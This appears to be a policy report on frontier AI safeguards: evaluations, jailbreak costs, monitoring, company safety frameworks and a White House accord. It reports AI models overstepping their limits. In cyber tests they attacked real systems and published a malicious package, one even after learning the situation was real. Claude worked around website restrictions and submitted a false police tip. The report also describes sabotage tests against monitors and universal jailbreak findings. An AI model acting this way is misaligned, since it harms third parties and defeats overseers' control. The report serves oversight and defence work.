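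Later studies suggest that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models then needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine as they would have without filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

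Maiwald and colleagues found less encouraging results for specialised biological tools. They trained protein models of five sizes on data without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their other predictions. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but even for the largest it cost only about $80, given access to the right sequences. If the twentyfold improvement from DETER carried over to these models, the cost would still be only $1,600.

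Researchers also disagree about why filtering worked. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that much of the models' apparent resistance to tampering did not come from the missing knowledge.

Filtering is therefore worth doing because it is cheap and may stop people who lack the data or skill to reverse it. But a developer shouldn't rely on it alone to justify releasing a model that would otherwise cross a biology threshold. Before release, testers should try to restore the missing ability and report how much money and expertise it took.

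### How far open models lag

Open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the overall gap at four to eight months in December 2025. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its tests included GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The research group Epoch AI found an overall gap of about four months, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, although Epoch used a generous definition of catching up.

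The public evidence is thinner in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. The leading closed models already outperform human experts on SecureBio's biology tests, so a lag of a few months leaves little time before open models do the same.

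The lag also roughly measures how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability scarce. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on September 1, 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would arrive between January and April 2027. The lag could be longer for the hardest tasks, but governments should plan for the shorter estimate because defences take time to build.

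### The case for openness

In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them. Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, but they also have real benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can check a developer's claims and study a model's internal workings. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and defenders can search for software flaws without needing a foreign company's approval. Open weights also keep a few companies and countries from controlling who benefits from AI.

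Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and from Z.ai, so they have reason to favour openness. They nevertheless argue that open models need more cautious capability thresholds than closed ones, because the developer can't add protections or withdraw the model after release. They also note that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the danger from amateurs. An amateur could still use a copy that someone else runs as a service.

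They leave systemic risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse. But they warn that a flaw in a widely used open model can spread failures across many applications, and that a fix helps only those who choose to install it. However, an organisation with its own copy of a model can keep working if the developer's service breaks down.

The strongest argument for caution is that a developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged release, in which outsiders first get partial access and the developer watches for unexpected uses. For a model near a biology threshold, waiting a few months hinders researchers somewhat but leaves the developer free to decide later. Waiting achieves much less if an equally capable open model already exists.

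### Models used inside the company

Developers need to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so some of the most capable models run with the fewest protections. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

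The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. One model published a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models' instructions had wrongly described their environment as a simulation without internet access.

Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But the false instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway.

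Anthropic then found problems outside cyber tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Monitoring this slow can't prevent harm from an agent that acts within minutes.

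Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster control, a classifier that monitors for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. With the October report, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is more dependable because it works even if the classifier misses something, but it rules out realistic tests of tasks that need the live web.

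*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The incidents support this. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the attacks by Anthropic's internal research model, and OpenAI had to tighten its controls on Astra before anyone outside the company could buy it.

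The same rules can't apply inside and outside the company. If a law required every internal model to refuse dangerous requests, developers could no longer find out what their models can do. A better rule would let developers switch off refusals for tests, but require someone other than the test's designers to check that the test environment is isolated. It would also require live monitoring of agents that can act outside that environment, and set a deadline for telling anyone whose systems a model has reached.

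## Testing whether safeguards hold

A developer tests its safeguards mainly by asking people to attack them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a five-step procedure. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the ones it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans when to test them again, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan justify release.

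How a developer states the requirement for its safeguards determines what later tests can show. A usage policy forbids users to do something, whereas a requirement obliges the safeguards to stop them. The requirement should specify which attackers it covers. "No help with biological weapons" is too broad to test. Testers could work with an (invented) requirement that a biology graduate with a week to spare must not get detailed answers to more than one in ten of a set of forbidden questions. If a team of specialists defeats the safeguards after a month, the safeguards have still met the requirement, and the developer has to ask whether it was strict enough.

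### Each layer alone, then all together

The Frontier Model Forum argues for testing layers both separately and together. Separate tests find weak components early and show what to repair. Combined tests are closer to what a real attacker faces and can expose gaps between components that each work properly, as with Anthropic's first pair of classifiers, each of which checked only half of the conversation.

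But a combined test can hide a fault in the model, because if the classifiers block every dangerous request, testers never learn what the model would have answered. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which FAR.AI published in 2025, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. A model may look safe only because it is not very capable, in which case nobody knows whether its safeguards would be good enough for a more capable successor. Good results with safeguards on also do not show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

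SecureBio found a hidden fault of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra. It received the model on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release, and published a summary on December 2. The versions shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. The table shows how many requests each version refused on one benchmark of hazardous biology tasks.

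| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusal training | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" version, never released | No | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | Yes | On | 100% |

With the classifiers off, the early version behaved on this benchmark almost as if it had no refusal training. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request without classifiers. One layer of safeguards had therefore stopped working, but testing only the production versions would not have revealed this, because they refused every request throughout.

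The fault mattered because an attacker may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or a developer may switch them off for vetted researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 100 gets past the classifiers. If the model behind them answers nearly everything, an attacker needs about 100 attempts. If the model refuses 95% of what reaches it, the attacker needs about 2,000. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, which is optimistic because the same jailbreak may work on both.

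OpenAI's fix may have been narrow. The company made it within a week of learning which benchmark the model had failed, and a narrow fix would produce the same perfect score as a thorough one. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model on requests OpenAI had never seen. Even a model that refuses 100 out of 100 requests could have a true failure rate of almost 3%. However, the 2.1% figure makes the early version look slightly worse than it was, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless before helping. SecureBio warns that such help could still carry over to harmful uses.

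### Letting outsiders try

A developer's own staff know the system best but may share its blind spots, so the Forum also lists specialist firms, academic researchers and bounty programmes as possible testers. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, for example by letting them send requests faster, so that the results err on the side of caution. Under agreements from May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may give US government testers models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

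A test's independence depends on who controls it. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from Astra but kept control of its own methods, and it checked its work against AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent assessments. It did not control the schedule, and the final report came four days before launch. That left enough time to confirm an existing fix but hardly enough to make a new one.

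Evaluators can choose different tests, which makes models hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations to address this. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and say how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report in a standard form how easily testers got past the safeguards and how well the model performed afterwards, since a jailbreak can make the model less capable.

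GovAI recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model. This is sensible because OpenAI alone offers several levels of cyber access, which a single figure could not describe. GovAI also recommends that developers specify how their safeguards become stricter as uplift grows within a capability tier, and how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. Without a rule for making safeguards stricter, a model that has barely crossed a threshold could get the same protection as one far beyond it. Finally, GovAI recommends trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

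Measuring how much harmless work safeguards block requires a good set of harmless questions. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark includes hazardous questions that a model should refuse and benign ones that it should answer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost every model answered almost every benign question, and that the lowest score was 75%. But biologists who complain of blocked research often ask dual-use questions, which a set of clearly benign questions leaves out. A shared benchmark should therefore also include legitimate questions that look dangerous.

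GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for all layers and indicate which attackers a deployment can resist. A composite can hide bad results for one layer behind good results for another. Excellent classifiers give little protection if anyone can pass the identity check that switches them off, so the level should depend on the easiest route open to an attacker.

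### How much effort safeguards withstand

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Since its experts always found a jailbreak, AISI measured how long they took. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

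Safeguards outside biology have improved much more slowly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) estimated that a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes this gap to some classifiers covering only one kind of misuse, and to requests with few legitimate uses being easier to block. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the most capable model has the best safeguards, because their strength depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

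Cybersecurity safeguards have since become harder to defeat. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Testers can confirm a repair only by repeating the attack on the version that customers use.

Expert hours are an imperfect measure of the effort an attack takes. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. But in February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may be becoming an increasingly unreliable measure.

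*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions and calculated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested, and $24 covered cyber alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards could be broken for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for them this way would cost more than $14,000.

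The comparison is useful for ranking models but not for certifying them. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of successful techniques about tenfold. A cost of $14,000 might deter an impulsive individual, but it would not deter a state or a criminal gang. The low figures are more informative than the high ones. Every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known type that other developers already defend against, and its proposed minimum standard includes only attacks of this kind. Regulators could require that minimum soon because developers would not need to invent new defenses to meet it.

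### Safety cases

A developer can use a safety case to argue that the residual risk is acceptable, which figures in hours and dollars do not show. GovAI defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular deployment. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one for cyber risk based on the argument that the model lacked the relevant capabilities, because this was the simplest and best understood argument.

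The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case that relies on safeguards, for models that may have dangerous capabilities. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past each component of the safeguards, then combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards together would delay an attacker. An "uplift model" uses this delay to estimate how many people would give up and how much harm the rest would cause.

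In the invented attack described earlier, an unprotected model adds $400 million of expected harm a year and society tolerates $100 million, so at most a quarter of attackers can be allowed to get past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 60 hours to do so, and 80% of would-be attackers give up or lose their accounts before then. The other 20% get the model's full help, so the model adds $80 million of expected harm a year and the developer can release it. If someone then publishes a technique that takes an hour, and only 30% of attackers still fail, the added harm rises to $280 million a year, which is over the limit.

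The estimate is weak because nobody has observed what share of attackers give up. The Frontier Model Forum suggests surveying experts and then checking which assumptions affect the result most. If the experts in this example thought that between 10% and 40% of attackers would get through, the added harm would be between $40 million and $160 million. The case would then not show that the model is safe enough, and the developer would need stronger safeguards or better evidence.

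The company that wants to sell the model also writes the case for the model's safeguards, so the AI Security Institute recommends asking outsiders to critique that case and publishing a version without sensitive details. The main benefit is that critics can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attackers

Tests that consist only of hostile requests don't measure how often a classifier flags harmless ones, and in ordinary use these false alarms can far outnumber the real ones. Suppose that ten out of a million conversations are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten malicious conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, even though the classifier would judge 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

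If a person takes five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes 84 hours, or about two weeks' work. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rates would require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The Forum notes that human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems, but that human review is slow and raises privacy concerns when it involves reading users' conversations.

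A second, slower classifier can reduce reviewers' workload. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 9 real alarms and 50 false ones. A developer can also block answers automatically at a low threshold and use a higher one to decide when to involve a human reviewer or suspend an account.

Checking an account's history also helps, though less than it would if false alarms were random. In that case, about one in a million ordinary users with 20 conversations would trigger three or more false alarms, while an attacker who kept trying would soon trigger three alarms. In practice, some legitimate users trigger false alarms repeatedly because of their work. A virologist, for example, may ask questions every day that resemble an attacker's.

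A classifier's flags are much less informative in heavily dual-use fields. If the ten attackers are among 50,000 conversations about computer security, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the legitimate ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms while catching the same nine or ten attackers. A flagged conversation is then less than five times as likely to be malicious as an average one, compared with more than 900 times in the first example.

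An alarm in such a field is weak evidence of misuse and should not by itself lead to a ban. The developer can learn more by checking who users are before they start, then reserving human review for accounts whose activity does not match their stated purpose. For unvetted users, Anthropic accepts false alarms to keep a wide safety margin.

### Monitoring after release

Safeguards that held at launch may fail later as attackers develop new techniques. The AI Security Institute's safety case therefore relies on a continuous signal of risk, such as repeated testing or a bounty for new jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing periods, to check that old weaknesses had not returned. Repeat tests would catch a fault like the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra only if testers also ran them with the classifiers off.

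Outsiders who find a bypass have little encouragement to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reporting channels that vary by company, secrecy agreements, and companies with a reason to play down findings. Looking for harmful answers also violates developers' usage policies, and legal protections for security researchers may not apply. Both write from experience, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, so they have an interest in better terms for testers. But developers would benefit too, because a researcher who fears punishment may say nothing while an attacker uses the same technique.

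Monitoring also has to be fast enough for the domain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. In biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help, a week's delay might still leave time to intervene. In cybersecurity, a week is too long when a model can take over a test network in five hours. Developers should publish how long they take to detect misuse and to respond, alongside the share of attacks they block.

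Monitors that watch AI agents need different tests. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that misuse safeguards are not designed to resist a model that deliberately works against them. Researchers test for this by having a model attempt sabotage and checking whether the safeguards hold. In November 2026, AISI warned that these results can be misleading because of how testers choose the model's sabotage strategy. For example, a monitor may catch clumsy sabotage but miss a more patient attempt.

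### When to tighten safeguards or withdraw a model

Once someone finds a bypass, the developer has to judge how serious it is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can learn of it. Anthropic may raise the calculated level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it, which is a good protection against wishful thinking.

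A bypass scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, however easy it is to use. Those tools include other AI models, so the baseline for comparison changes as those models improve, as it does for some capability thresholds.

The comparison with other models became important in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, forcing Anthropic to suspend both worldwide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that the models returned starting July 1 with additional restrictions.

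Anthropic had prepared more thoroughly for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It said it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch. It also said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But this did not rule out narrower bypasses, and a report described Fable 5 finding software vulnerabilities and demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. 9to5Google reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration.

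If Anthropic is right, the suspension denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, and it left defenders without the models for almost three weeks. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had the most to gain from the result. An outside evaluator with access to all the models could have repeated it within days. The episode also still inconveniences users, because the safeguards on the returned Fable 5 trigger more easily.

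Tightening the safeguards is enough if the developer can close the gap before an attacker could complete an attack. In biology, a repair within days may be quick enough, provided the developer also searches its records for anyone who has already used the bypass. In cybersecurity, an attack may take only hours, so the developer should first switch off the affected function or limit it to vetted users, then repair it. Withdrawing the whole model makes sense when a broad bypass is public, the developer does not expect to repair it soon, and the model gives attackers help they cannot get elsewhere. Developers should write down these conditions before release, since every day of withdrawal costs them revenue.

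A model is easiest to withdraw before anyone depends on it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused new training for two weeks and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role, and no customer lost a service.

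## Requiring safeguards through company commitments

Deciding in advance when to withdraw a model helps only if someone holds the developer to that decision. Laws in California and the European Union now make parts of safety frameworks compulsory, but companies still write the frameworks and mostly judge their own compliance.

### Who decides, and who can say no

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and whether its plans for the models can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway. This second check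 is sensible because any company with strong competitors can use that argument.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. According to METR, the same group also approves the threat models, which describe how a harm could occur and are the basis for the thresholds. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has missed a danger therefore has to persuade the same group that will later judge the model.

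Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the response once a model reached a warning level. A council is harder for one executive to overrule informally, but it makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision. None of the three companies gives a regulator or outside evaluator a veto.

Some companies commit to much less. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them. The table shows which elements METR found in six of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

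| Element | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | xAI | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting a release | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| When or how often to test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Some form of accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A procedure for changing the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

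All twelve companies explained how they might change their frameworks, but only nine set conditions for holding back a release, and only eight for halting development. Meta set one of the clearest conditions, promising to stop development if a model reached the company's critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, though Meta itself would decide whether it could be.

### What outsiders get to see

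OpenAI and Google publish most of their safety evidence in documents that accompany major releases. Anthropic does this too, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and some internal ones. The report must explain what risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Reports published only at release would not cover such a model while it remained internal.

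Anthropic can leave things out of the public version of a Risk Report, but it must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful because an employee who has read the full report is well placed to notice if the public version is misleading.

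Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model's ability to replace the rare experts needed for a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger a review, though the trust may ask for one. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

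The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on the goodwill of AI companies. The trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential details.

### How the promises changed

All three leading developers now allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In April, OpenAI said it may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, because the rival would already have raised the general level of risk. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce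 it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made smaller changes that spring. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before reaching it, because it said dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May, the month it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for those protections to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of novices using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by an employee. The reasoning fits the threat, but the timing was awkward because the company relaxed the standard just as it had to comply.

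The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Under the previous version, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version introduced the split between Anthropic's own plans and its more demanding recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

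An invented example shows why a company might reason this way. Suppose three developers can each pay $300 million a year for a safeguard, and each safeguard saves every one of them $150 million a year by preventing scandals that would hurt the whole industry. A developer that acts alone loses $150 million. If all three act, each pays $300 million and saves $450 million, for a net gain of $150 million. But a developer that lets the other two pay gains $300 million without spending anything. The companies can solve this problem if each promises to pay as long as the others do, but only if each can check what the others are doing.

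Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on such checks. They apply only to models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and only in these two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
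- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

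Critics objected to the change itself as well as to the new text. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. This is a serious drawback even if Anthropic's reasoning is right, because people will give less weight to its next promise. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it announced the change and gave its reasons before any situation arose in which the old promise would have forced it to stop alone.

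Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments, although the company says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. One goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties run between April and September. This suggests that non-binding goals can lead to real safety work, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

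The four revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic required itself to disclose redactions in its public reports, as its previous report had already done, but dropped the requirement to give the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. The board approves every change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn that a safeguard has become optional until that day.

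### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that the president now uses instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, were not among the signatories. The text fits on one page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should establish four layers of control:

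1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
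4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This is how banks and other large companies often organise financial controls, and it covers internal use as well as public releases. It also requires more than Anthropic's yearly outside check, since the auditor must assess whether the controls work, not just whether the company followed its procedures. But the accord, as reported, sets no capability threshold and requires no particular safeguard, so a company could set up all four layers to supervise weak controls. Nvidia, whose framework had no capability thresholds in December 2025, could sign without adding any.

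The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

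The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table follows the White House statement as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
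| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must end and who may read it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the full controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether all six companies will use the same standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

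The last commitment is the weakest. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so they have not promised a meeting. The first meeting may also achieve little, because the directors could meet before there is an audit to read. The standards need to be in place only by the same date, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

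The statement calls for controls that monitor models' alignment "around critical areas". If that phrase refers to the risks named in the accord, it covers cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to other systems. Even then, each company must decide for itself how capable a model must be before it needs stronger controls. A regulator that wants to build firmer requirements on the accord should begin by asking companies to state that level in writing.

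Finding suitable auditors may also be difficult. The companies had four weeks from the meeting to hire them, and Anthropic wrote in July that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for outside review of its Risk Reports. An accounting firm can check whether a team holds its meetings and closes its tickets, but judging whether a biological classifier works requires specialists, and there are few of them. Anthropic's criteria for reviewers would be a good model for the other five companies, because a firm that gets all its income from AI developers has a reason to be lenient.

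The accord creates no legal duties and, as reported, sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it "nonbinding" but says the December meeting "adds heft". The government can apply pressure in other ways. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In June, export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market. A company might therefore keep a voluntary promise out of fear of what the government could do under other powers, but neither the company nor the public can know in advance which failures would provoke a response.

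### The case for voluntary rules

Companies can act faster than legislatures. The six signatories agreed to hire auditors within 93 days of signing the accord, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some revisions fixed problems, such as a threshold for automated research that readers could interpret in two ways.

Developers also know things that legislators would have to learn from them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified how much computing power to use to get the best performance from a model in tests, and required a fixed safety margin between the models tested and the danger level. A year later the company dropped both rules, because new research can make a specific method obsolete and nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to justify a precise margin. If a law had contained the same numbers, developers might have spent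 years complying with them to no purpose. This is a strong argument against writing test methods into a statute, though a law could still require testing and leave the methods to a regulator.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition can promote safety practices, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

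The spread of safety frameworks partly supports him. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve frameworks existed, so the idea had spread without a law requiring it. But twenty companies had promised a framework, and Cohere's had neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting anything. Competition for staff and reputation was better at getting companies to publish frameworks than at getting them to adopt the strictest commitments.

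### Self-judgement, competition and missing penalties

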